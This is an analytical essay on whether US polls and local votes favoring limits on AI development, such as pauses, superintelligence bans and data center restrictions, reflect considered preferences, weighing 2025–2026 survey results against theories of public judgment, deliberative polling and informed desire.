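# Public Support for Restricting AI Development: Do Polls and Votes Reflect Considered Preferences?

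## What a considered preference is and how one could be recognized

Large majorities tell pollsters that artificial intelligence (AI) is developing too fast, and in November 2026 voters in dozens of US localities backed limits on data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Campaigners for restrictions cite such results as the will of the public. The results could also reflect something weaker, such as a passing worry or a dislike of the only alternative offered. Some evidence that can distinguish these possibilities comes from research on AI, and some comes from biotechnology, where people have voted on bans and moratoria for more than thirty years.

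A stated preference is what a person says they want in a survey or on a ballot. A considered preference is what the person wants after learning the relevant facts, hearing the opposing case and facing the trade-offs. A durable preference stays much the same over years, whether or not the person has thought it through.

### What "strong public buy-in" would require

At least one prominent proposal depends on telling considered preferences from unconsidered ones. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. It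 does not set a threshold for buy-in, specify how to measure it or name a body to judge it.

Under the statement, lifting the prohibition requires public buy-in, but imposing it does not. Someone with no view on superintelligence has not bought in, and so helps keep in place a prohibition they never asked for. Evidence that the public has not agreed to superintelligence is therefore weaker than evidence that the public wants it prohibited, and the publicity for the statement conflates the two. Hardin (2026) writes in the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that buy-in is sorely lacking, and cites the institute's own US poll, in which 5% favored unregulated development. In the same announcement, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure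 seems to count everyone who did not choose unregulated development, which would include people who wanted only regulation and people who were unsure.

A respondent who wants AI limited may be thinking of limits on research into new methods, on training models stronger than today's, on deployment in schools or hospitals, or on physical infrastructure such as data centers. A halt on training would leave existing chatbots in use. If a county refuses a data center, the company can still build in another county. A resident who opposes the building may not object to AI at all.

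Limits also differ in form. Mandatory standards let development continue if developers meet legal safety requirements. A moratorium, usually called a pause in AI debates, halts an activity for a fixed term or until some condition holds. A ban has no set end. Even close observers disagree about which of these the statement proposes. Headlines called it a ban, including Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called it a moratorium. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says in Hardin's announcement that it is neither a ban nor a moratorium "in the usual sense" and only requires adequate safety measures.

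By the definitions above, it is a moratorium because it ends once two conditions hold. The difference matters for reading polls because a single figure can combine support for a ban with support for a moratorium. The institute reported that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. According to Transformer's breakdown, that figure includes 30% who said it should never be developed, which would be a ban, and 34% who said it should be developed only after confirmation of safety and control, which would be a moratorium.

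### Yankelovich's public judgment and Fishkin's informed opinion

In *How Public Opinion Really Works*, the American pollster Daniel Yankelovich (1992) argued that opinion on a complex issue takes at least ten years to mature and passes through seven stages. People become aware of a problem, feel that it is urgent, and discover that there are choices. They resist the drawbacks of each choice through wishful thinking, then weigh the choices against one another. Finally, they take a stand intellectually, and later accept it morally and emotionally. Yankelovich called the result public judgment, and it can be recognized when people's views are stable and consistent and they accept the consequences. A poll in which most people say that AI is moving too fast is compatible with the second stage, urgency, when people mainly demand that somebody do something.

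Congress once mistook the public's sense of urgency about a problem for a considered judgment about how to solve it. In the 1980s, polls showed that 69% of older Americans were deeply concerned about the cost of catastrophic illness and supported a program to deal with it. In 1988 Congress capped their out-of-pocket hospital costs at $2,000 and raised Medicare premiums to pay for the cap. It had to repeal the law a year and a half later because, according to Yankelovich, older Americans had never been ready to accept the premiums.

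Support for President Clinton's health plan also fell. Yankelovich (2004), in *Yankelovich Offers Perspectives On 14 Years Of Practice*, recalled that it averaged 71% across 17 polls, then dropped to 34% as people began to see the costs and inconveniences. These figures come from a talk and are given without the question wording. The size of the drop deserves some caution, because an interviewer who raises only drawbacks will lower support for almost anything. Still, Yankelovich is right that a reported 70% looks the same whether the opinion behind it is firm or about to change. According to MediaPost, he devised a "Mushiness Index" in the early 1980s to deal with this problem. Faunalytics' *Overcoming The Illusion Of Public Opinion* describes the index as four questions that separate firm positions from weak ones.

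One weakness of this account is that it can define maturity by the answer a person reaches. In 1992 Yankelovich expected that Americans would take many years to accept the need to ration and regulate health care, and he treated that acceptance as the mature position. But a person could understand the cost, agree to pay it, and still want every treatment for everyone. If maturity is judged by the answer, observers on either side of the debate over pausing AI can call the other side immature.

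The political scientist James Fishkin, in *Nation in a Room*, avoids this by judging the conditions under which people form an opinion. He argues that ordinary polls miss considered opinion for three reasons. First, one vote among millions makes so little difference that most people sensibly don't study the issues, which the economist Anthony Downs called rational ignorance. Second, people talk mostly to others who agree with them. Third, some answers are non-attitudes, which respondents with no settled view make up on the spot. When George Bishop of the University of Cincinnati asked about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", people offered opinions on it, although no such law existed. The Washington Post later proposed repealing the fictitious act on its twentieth anniversary, and people offered opinions on that too.

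Fishkin's remedy is the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing, small-group discussion and questions to experts. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) list conditions for deliberation, none of which favors a particular answer. Participants support their arguments with reasonably accurate facts and hear a counterargument to each one. They listen as well as talk, judge claims on their merits regardless of who makes them, and consider every view with a significant following.

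Not every case followed the pattern of the Clinton plan. Fishkin reports that in deliberative polls for electric companies in and around Texas, the share of people willing to pay more on their bills for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. Considering a cost can therefore strengthen a preference. In Denmark, deliberation before the 2000 referendum on the euro produced no appreciable change, which Fishkin and Luskin attribute to the six referendums on European matters that Danes had already been through. Opinions may stay the same during deliberation because people have already debated the issue.

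Yankelovich thought the role of information was hugely overrated. In his view, people reach judgment by working through an issue emotionally and morally, and extra facts help little with that. But Fishkin and Luskin found that the participants who ended up knowing the most accounted for a disproportionate share of the net change in opinion. This is evidence that information matters, although the people who learned most may simply have been those who took the exercise most seriously.

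### The fully informed self

Philosophers have asked, for the single individual, why an opinion formed under better conditions should carry more authority than the one the person started with. Under a full-information account, what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Such theories of personal good were not designed for interpreting polls, but they are the most exact statements available of what "considered" might mean.

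Richard Brandt published a test for rational desires in 1979, which Sennett describes in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. In the test, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, a person with a desire considers relevant information repeatedly, vividly and at an appropriate time. Only the information may influence the desire, so Brandt excluded the prestige of a speaker, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and artificially induced feelings. Brandt calls a desire irrational if it would not survive this process, and rational otherwise.

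Most campaign material would fail as a test of this kind. The superintelligence statement would, because the Future of Life Institute presents it to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. Deferring to experts on a technical risk can be sensible, but a preference based on deference lasts only as long as trust in them does, and someone who holds it may never have heard the opposing case.

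Brandt accepted that, under his definition, a desire learned so early and so firmly that no fact can shift it counts as rational. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater who knows all the dangers would then have a rational desire to overeat. Surveys that compare opinions before and after hearing counterarguments have the same problem. A respondent who opposes AI throughout may have thought the matter through or may simply be immovable, and would give the same answers either way.

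In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) defines the idealized self more carefully. He imagines A+, a version of a person A who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's constitution, circumstances and history, and whose reasoning has no defects. The test is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take A's place. It isn't what A+ wants for himself, because A+ has no use for further information, while A may badly need it.

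Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make things worse. Lonnie-Plus, the version of Lonnie who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton adds in a footnote that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to change the preferences one expresses. This is a problem for informed surveys, because the briefing may partly create the opinion that the second questionnaire records.

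Lonnie has an obvious reason to listen to Lonnie-Plus, because he wants to feel better and Lonnie-Plus knows how. Connie Rosati raised harder cases, which Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review. In one, a woman hurts her friends by listing their faults. To understand what this does to them, her ideal advisor must feel an empathy that she lacks. The advisor's wishes for her then rest on a concern she does not share, so she has no more reason to follow them than a person who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would. Rosati also doubts that an ideal advisor is possible. An advisor who could appreciate from the inside both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness would have no settled character on which to base a preference between them.

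David Sobel's objection resembles this second point more than the first. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. One of his examples was that nobody can sample all their possible first kisses, because someone who has already been kissed can't experience another kiss as a first. Sobel later defended idealization against David Enoch, who had asked why anyone who grounds a person's good in desires should look past the desires the person actually has. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that a desire based on a false picture of an option is for the option as the person imagines it, and in that sense is not for the real option.

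This answer also gives the best reason to care about considered preferences in politics. A voter who backs a pause because they wrongly believe it has no drawbacks, or rejects one because of a drawback it wouldn't have, is judging a different policy from the one on the ballot.

Rosati's objections are weaker against considered preferences about AI than against a theory of the good life, because people want limits on AI largely for what the limits would prevent or protect, and facts plainly bear on such wants. Norlin also points out that Rosati's arguments count against accounts that require complete knowledge, and that Rosati might accept one that required only what a person is capable of knowing. Only this weaker standard is usable for superintelligence, because A+ would know whether such a system would stay under human control, and nobody alive does. A considered preference about superintelligence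 therefore has to include a view on how to act without knowing this.

### Votes count without a test of reflection

Fishkin and Luskin define political equality as counting everyone's preferences equally. Democracies do not ask voters to explain their reasoning, and a ballot cast on a whim counts as much as one cast after a month of reading. Any test of reflection can therefore look like a way to give some people's views less weight. American officials once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, so there is good reason to be suspicious. A citizen who took no part in a deliberative poll and disagrees with its result can also fairly ask why the changed opinions of a few hundred strangers should count as the will of the public.

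The reply is that whether people have reflected on a question affects what their answers are evidence of, but not their right to answer. A vote to block a data center is binding even if half the voters misread the ballot. But someone who cites that vote as proof that the public wants AI development to stop is making a factual claim, and whether voters understood and weighed the question is relevant to that claim.

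Legislators face the same issue. They can follow their constituents' wishes, do what they think best, or do what their constituents would support if well informed. The representatives Fishkin spoke with said they should represent informed opinion. But politicians can use that standard to excuse ignoring voters altogether, since anyone can assert that an informed public would agree with them. The assertion is credible only if someone has measured what people think once they are well informed.

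A preference for letting AI development continue must pass the same tests as a preference for restricting it. If people dropped their support for a ban after hearing arguments against it, that would not show that they had a considered preference for continued development.

### Five tests

The accounts above yield five questions that data on opinion can help to answer.

1. Does the preference survive rewording and rival options? Opinions on a law that never existed show that a question can create its own answers, and a non-attitude is likely to follow the wording. Rival options matter because a yes to a pause, when the pause is the only policy on offer, may just be a no to doing nothing. Some movement is innocent: if the new wording describes a different policy, a different answer is reasonable.

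2. Do people act on it? Accepting the consequences of a view means paying for it in money, time or votes, as older Americans in 1988 turned out not to want to do. Inaction is harder to read than action. By the logic of rational ignorance, someone can care a good deal about AI and still conclude that one more letter to a senator will change nothing.

3. Does it survive information and counterargument? Brandt's and Railton's accounts lead here, and so do Fishkin and Luskin's conditions. The information has to include the best case against the respondent's view. Because an immovable opinion passes as easily as a thoughtful one, it helps to know whether respondents learned anything.

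4. Does it survive discussion? This needs a test of its own because people left alone with balanced material do not absorb it evenly. In the Danish poll on the euro, Fishkin reports, supporters of the euro prepared for the event by learning the facts that favored joining, and opponents learned the facts that favored staying out. By the end of a weekend of talking with each other and questioning experts, each side had learned the other's facts.

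5. Does it last? The political scientist Philip Converse examined a panel of Americans who answered the same questions repeatedly between 1956 and 1960, and noticed that on obscure subjects some people's answers varied almost at random. An answer that holds for years is not noise of that sort.

A durable preference may still be a mistake. Americans have told pollsters for decades that they want less spending on foreign aid. Before a deliberative poll in 2003, only 19% of the sample knew that foreign aid took up 1% of the federal budget or less. Afterwards 64% knew, and Fishkin reports that a majority for cutting aid had become a majority for increasing it. A preference can also be considered without being durable. Someone who supports prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe ought to drop that support once they agree, and doing so would be a sign that the person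 had meant the condition.

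## What people say they want in polls

In 2025 and 2026, about two-thirds of Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast, and similar shares backed nearly every limit the pollsters described. These polls interviewed only Americans, so they don't measure opinion in other countries. Some used probability panels, for which the pollster draws households at random and invites the people who live there. Others used opt-in panels of people who had signed up, usually for a small payment, and weighted the answers so that the sample resembled the country's population.

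### The pace of AI

In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, with "not sure" as a fourth option. Of these, 63% said too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. In September, AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked a similar question about AI in the US. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too quickly, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 27% said about right and 8% too slow.

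The two headline figures are almost the same, but the answers behind them differ. Only about 1% of the AP-NORC sample gave no opinion. Among people who chose a speed, 75% of the Pew sample said too fast, compared with 65% of the AP-NORC sample. One explanation is that many of the people who told Pew they were not sure would have chosen "about right" if pressed. If so, the two polls are consistent, and about a sixth of the public has no view on the question unless pushed to give one.

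The same problem can produce a false trend. In the Economist/YouGov poll of May 9–11, 71% said too fast and nobody was unsure (YouGov, 2026). Three weeks later, 65% said too fast in response to a similar question, and about 12% chose none of the three speeds (YouGov, 2026). In late July the figure was 63% (YouGov, 2026). Among people who chose a speed, the share saying too fast was 71%, then 74%, then 71%, so the drop in the headline figures doesn't show that concern was falling.

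It is also unclear what kind of AI people have in mind when they say AI is moving too quickly. When Pew Research Center asked respondents for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or something from science fiction, and fewer than 1% named AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Some people who say "too quickly" may be thinking of homework, search results or customer service, and may have no opinion on whether companies should train more powerful models.

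The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers a September poll, is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

### Mandatory standards

Pollsters mostly ask about mandatory standards indirectly, through questions about whether the government is doing enough. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of adults say the government does too little to regulate how AI is used, and 13% say it does enough. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% said in June and July that the government had done "too little", 22% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much".

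These questions do not name a specific rule, so someone who wants labels on AI-generated pictures and someone who wants every large training run to require a government license will both say the government is doing too little. When Quinnipiac University asked about specific rules for AI-generated images and audio in political ads, 38% wanted a ban, 45% wanted disclosure and 11% wanted no regulation.

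Other pollsters asked how strict regulation should be, or how soon it should come. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59% favored strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation. That 59% is the lowest support for regulation among these polls, and it comes from the only question that mentions a possible drawback of regulation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters in a Fox News poll called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent.

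People can want more regulation of AI without rejecting it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in the center's winter survey, 43% of those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive still said the government had done too little. In the whole sample, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, so many people want more regulation from a government they expect to do it badly. These views are consistent, but the lack of confidence may weaken support for any bill that puts a particular agency in charge. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey and found that people who trust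 government more are more likely to favor both slowing AI and banning advanced forms of it, while people who trust AI companies more are less likely to. These are correlations, so they don't show that greater trust in government would raise support.

### A pause, and a ban on superintelligence

In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% of adults favored a temporary pause on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place", while 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. Those who favored it strongly made up 36% of the sample. Verasight, a survey company, paid for the poll itself. It began the question by telling respondents that some experts have proposed the pause, and gave no argument against one.

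In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of respondents wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% wanted development to be slow and heavily regulated. This 64% is a separate result from the survey's identical figure for opposition to superintelligence. Since 64% and 73% add up to 137%, at least 37% of respondents endorsed both the pause and regulated development. The two are compatible, because a country could pause first and regulate afterwards, but the survey doesn't show which people would choose if they had to pick one.

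Respondents to this survey distinguished between kinds of AI. After reading short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, 17% said that expert-level AI should never be developed, and 30% said the same of superhuman AI. The two figures should have been about equal if people had been objecting to anything called AI.

In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, but did not print the question. The result covers the whole bill, so voters who liked the pause but not the ban could not support one without the other.

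A poll's sponsor matters because it chooses the questions and decides what to publish. The Future of Life Institute released its survey three days before it launched its call for a prohibition. Data for Progress is a progressive firm, and it was polling on a bill by two progressives. The AI Policy Institute, which ran a survey in June 2026, also favors limits. No organization that campaigns against limits sponsored any of the polls described here. Still, the campaigners' numbers are similar to other pollsters' where they can be compared. The Future of Life Institute found 73% support for heavy regulation, close to Quinnipiac's 74%, and 64% support for a pause, a little below Verasight's 67%. Fewer comparisons are possible for a ban, because the recent figures come from the Future of Life Institute and Data for Progress.

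The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people regard digital minds, tracks US opinion in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023 it added questions on AI safety. It found that 69% of respondents supported a six-month pause on AI development, and 71% supported regulation that slows AI down. A ban on general AI smarter than humans had 63% support, and a global ban on data centers large enough to train such systems had 64%. Global bans on sentient AI, on AI-enhanced humans and on robot-human hybrids each had between 70% and 72% support.

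The AIMS answers vary little between policies, although one would expect a six-month pause to be far more popular than a permanent worldwide ban. Perhaps the same people sincerely support all of the policies, or perhaps many were expressing general unease and would have said yes to whatever they were asked about next. One result favors the second reading. When the institute asked people whether they *opposed* regulation that slows AI, 37% said they did, although 71% had supported it in the version that asked about support. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least some of the answers depended on how the question was worded.

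Far more people support a ban than believe the most drastic argument for one. In the poll that ended on June 1, YouGov asked about AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that a superintelligence would kill everyone, no matter who built it, and 22% agreed while 50% disagreed. Most supporters of a ban must therefore have other reasons. They may see a smaller chance of disaster, worry about job losses or dislike the companies involved.

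Polls find support for AI research as well as for limits on the most advanced systems. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults conducted for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. In it, 61% agreed that they support research involving AI, about 20% disagreed and 19% neither agreed nor disagreed. Only about 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits. The survey introduced AI with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend music, so respondents were probably not picturing superintelligence. If "AI research" is understood that way, only a minority would support a general halt.

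### A data center nearby

In the most recent results from three pollsters, between 60% and 65% of respondents opposed a data center in their own area. The agreement is partly luck, because Annenberg's winter survey found 49% opposed and Quinnipiac's poll, taken within weeks of it, found 65%. Either of two differences could account for that gap. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed the building, and 30% did. Quinnipiac also asked about an "AI data center", while Annenberg asked about "data centers".

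Quinnipiac University offered opponents three reasons for their opposition, none of which concerned AI itself. Electricity costs were cited by 72%, water use by 64% and noise by 41%. Someone who opposed the building because they feared what AI would do had no way to say so.

Opposition to data centers extends beyond people's own communities. YouGov found that 48% of Americans think new data centers are bad for the country, while 22% think they are good for it. A larger share, 60%, oppose one in their own community.

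The table gives the dates, samples and undecided shares for the main results.

| Question | Pollster and dates | Sample | For a limit, or says AI is too fast | Against, or content | Unsure, neutral or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Pew Research Center, Feb 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 adults, probability panel | 63% | 21% | 16% |
| Pace | AP-NORC, reported by Labow, Sept 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults, probability panel | 64% | 35% | 1% |
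| Pace | YouGov, May 9–11, 2026 | US adults, opt-in panel | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| Regulation | Quinnipiac University, March 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 adults, random phone numbers | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| Regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 adults, probability panel | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Regulation | Future of Life Institute, Sept 29–Oct 5, 2025 | 2,000 adults, text message and online panel | 73% | 12% | 15% |
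| Pause | Verasight, July 30–Aug 4, 2025 | 1,509 adults, mixed recruitment | 67% | 16% | 17% |
| Pause and ban | Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams, Sept 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| Local data center | Quinnipiac University, March 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 adults, random phone numbers | 65% | 24% | 11% |
| Local data center | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 adults, probability panel | 61% | 14% | 25% |
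| Local data center | YouGov, May 29–June 1, 2026 | US adults, opt-in panel | 60% | 24% | 16% |

### Party, sex and age

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want limits, but majorities of both usually do. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly. The gap was 9 points both in YouGov's early May poll and on the Sanders–Casar bill, which 63% of Republicans supported. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Some of that gap may reflect who is in office. Gottfried and colleagues report that Democrats have become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal since 2024.

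Quinnipiac University found that 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI. Concern was highest among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50% of whom were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. This suggests that worry about AI is not confined to people who have paid it no attention, although people are poor judges of their own knowledge.

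The polls contradict one another on how views of AI vary with age. YouGov found that 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. But in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. Similarly, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to data centers was highest among people under 30, at 70%, while YouGov found that it was lowest in that group, at 50%.

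YouGov's result differs from the others, possibly because its panel is opt-in, and young people who sign up to answer surveys for money may be unusually comfortable with technology. Gottfried and colleagues, who used a probability panel, also found young people more pessimistic, with 48% of adults under 30 expecting AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. I would trust the probability panels over YouGov's here.

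### Is opposition growing?

Only polls that repeat the same question can show whether opinion has changed. In 2023, 49% of AIMS respondents said that AI development was too fast, 30% were content with the pace and 19% were uncertain. The 64% figure from September 2026 is 15 points higher than that 49%, but the two polls differ in wording, sample and share of undecided people, so comparing them can't establish a trend.

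Quinnipiac asked several of the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, while the share with no opinion fell by 7 points and the share who expected more good fell by 4. Answers about education shifted in the same way, with "more harm" rising by 10 points and the undecided share falling from 15% to 9% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). These shifts seem to come more from undecided people making up their minds than from optimists changing theirs, though only repeated interviews with the same people could confirm this. Demand for more regulation rose less, from 69% to 74%.

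Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, almost back to its 2023 level. Other polls show negative feeling rising. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites YouGov polling in which negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years, and Rutgers found that the share of people angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Together, the polls suggest that opinion soured between 2025 and 2026, but whether it is more hostile than in 2023 depends on the question asked.

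The best evidence on how opinion has changed comes from Annenberg, because it interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would produce. It rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and even more among Republicans, from 39% to 54%. But the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%, which is within the margin of error, and the share expecting AI to harm the country did not rise. This is evidence against treating opposition to data centers as a measure of opposition to AI.

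The Annenberg Public Policy Center also calculated the correlation between people's first and second answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answers did not help predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for data centers. Even for how often people use AI, which is a habit rather than an opinion, it was only 0.66. Views on whether AI will be good or bad for the country were therefore about as steady as people's reports of their own behavior, which they would not be if people had made up their answers on the spot. However, the two answers were only four months apart, and Annenberg did not publish the correlation for the question on regulation.

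### What the totals can establish

The direction of opinion is beyond serious doubt. Between 1% and 8% of Americans say AI is moving too slowly, regardless of the pollster or how it recruited respondents. It is nearly as clear that concern about the pace is widespread. Majorities of both parties say AI is moving too fast, and 63% of the heaviest AI users in Annenberg's polling want the government to do more.

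The totals are much weaker evidence about which limit people want. Support for regulation, a pause and a ban mostly lies between 59% and 74%, and polls on the same policy differ as much as polls on different policies. Most respondents judged each limit separately, without ranking them.

The totals also don't measure what people would give up. About eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that around four in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI, while 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. Many people presumably want the government to keep AI under human control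 and also want the US to lead in it.

Two polls asked respondents to choose between caution and speed. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs, while 23% preferred speed, even if it leads to mistakes. In a Fox News poll described by Balara (2025), eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to manage AI's risks, and two in ten favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. So most respondents preferred caution even when the questions mentioned some downside to it. But neither question offered the current pace as an option, and Fox's cautious option did not mention that China might take the lead as a result.

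## How wording and the options offered change the answer

Most polls that find around two-thirds of Americans in favor of a limit on AI asked about that limit on its own. If a pollster adds a rival policy, an opposing argument or a fuller description, the same public can answer very differently. People may have had no opinion to begin with, or they may have had one and sensibly applied it to a different question. Telling these apart requires some idea of how people answer survey questions.

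### How people arrive at an answer

The older explanation, that many answers are non-attitudes, comes from Philip Converse's panel of 1956 to 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the match should have weakened with time. Converse concluded that a minority had a real and steady opinion on the question, while most of the others did not. This test needs at least three rounds of interviews, so it can't yet be applied to Annenberg's panel on AI, which has had two.

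Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, explained the instability differently. They doubted that most people hold opinions as specific as the questions pollsters ask. They argued that most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer with whichever ones come to mind at the time. Someone whose answers keep changing may have several conflicting thoughts rather than none.

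In this theory, an answer forms in three steps. First, the question brings some considerations to mind. A consideration is anything that inclines the respondent one way or the other, such as a news story about a drug designed with AI, or a cousin who lost a job to it. Recent thoughts, including those prompted by an earlier question, come to mind more easily. Next, the respondent averages these considerations. Finally, the respondent fits the result to the available answers. A slight lean toward caution becomes "support" if the only choices are support and oppose, but may become "neither" if that is offered.

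Suppose a woman has ten considerations about pausing AI, six in favor and four against. When an interviewer calls, three of them come to mind at random, and she answers according to the majority of those three. At least two of the three favor a pause in 80 of the 120 possible combinations, so she will support a pause two-thirds of the time, without changing her mind about any of the considerations. If the interviewer begins by mentioning one of her reasons in favor, so that it is always among the three, her chance of supporting a pause rises to 83%. If the interviewer mentions one of her reasons against, it falls to 42%. A pollster who surveyed many people like her could therefore find a large majority for a pause or a majority against it, depending on which reason the interviewer mentioned.

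A respondent might have ten considerations about pausing AI development, some for and some against, and answer from whichever ones the wording brings to mind. Her answers would then depend heavily on wording, even if she would always support a pause after weighing all ten. So a wording effect doesn't prove that people have no opinion, and a poll can understate considered support as easily as overstate it. Someone whose considerations all pointed the same way would give the same answer however the question was worded.

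Many Americans seem to have mixed views of AI. In a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), 57% said AI was moving too fast, but 41% were pessimistic about its future and 44% were optimistic. So at least 16% of the sample said "too fast" without being pessimistic.

Wording matters more on some subjects than on others. *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller, 1990) compared different framings of the same issues and found that the framing changed the pattern of support in two of four issue areas.

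Two polls from early 2023 show one of the largest discrepancies on AI. Monmouth University found in January that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. In April the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) put the figure at 48%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile robots to mind. Rethink Priorities offered more gradations between good and harm, so people who leaned slightly toward good could say so. In its poll 19% expected an even balance, compared with 46% in Monmouth's. The samples also differed, and Rethink Priorities could not say which difference was responsible.

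Adding a deadline can also change the answer. A YouGov poll from the same period gave no date, and 44% thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. When Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years, 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely, and 9% did for the next ten years.

### Agreeing with whatever the statement says

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Agreeing is polite, and it takes less effort than thinking of an objection. A statement also tends to bring to mind reasons why it might be true, and a respondent in a hurry may answer before considering why it might be false.

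Researchers can detect acquiescence by giving some people a statement and others its opposite. The AIMS survey did something close to this with its two versions of the question on regulation that slows AI. In one version, 71% supported such regulation, and in the other, 63% did not oppose it. If acquiescence inflated agreement equally in both, true support was about 67%, midway between the two figures. On that estimate, acquiescence added about four points, far too little to create the majority.

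The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on June 10 and 11, 2026, that used statements without reversed versions. In the survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Another statement combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. 84% agreed with it, but someone who accepted only one of the claims had no accurate way to answer. Between 6% and 8% disagreed with each of the three statements. Acquiescence probably raised agreement somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain gaps of more than 70 points.

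Support for a cautious-sounding policy can be high even when the policy makes no sense. In Oklahoma State University's monthly food survey for January 2015, about 80% of respondents supported mandatory labels on food containing DNA, nearly the same share as supported labels on genetically modified food. Almost all food contains DNA, so the label would go on vegetables, meat and bread.

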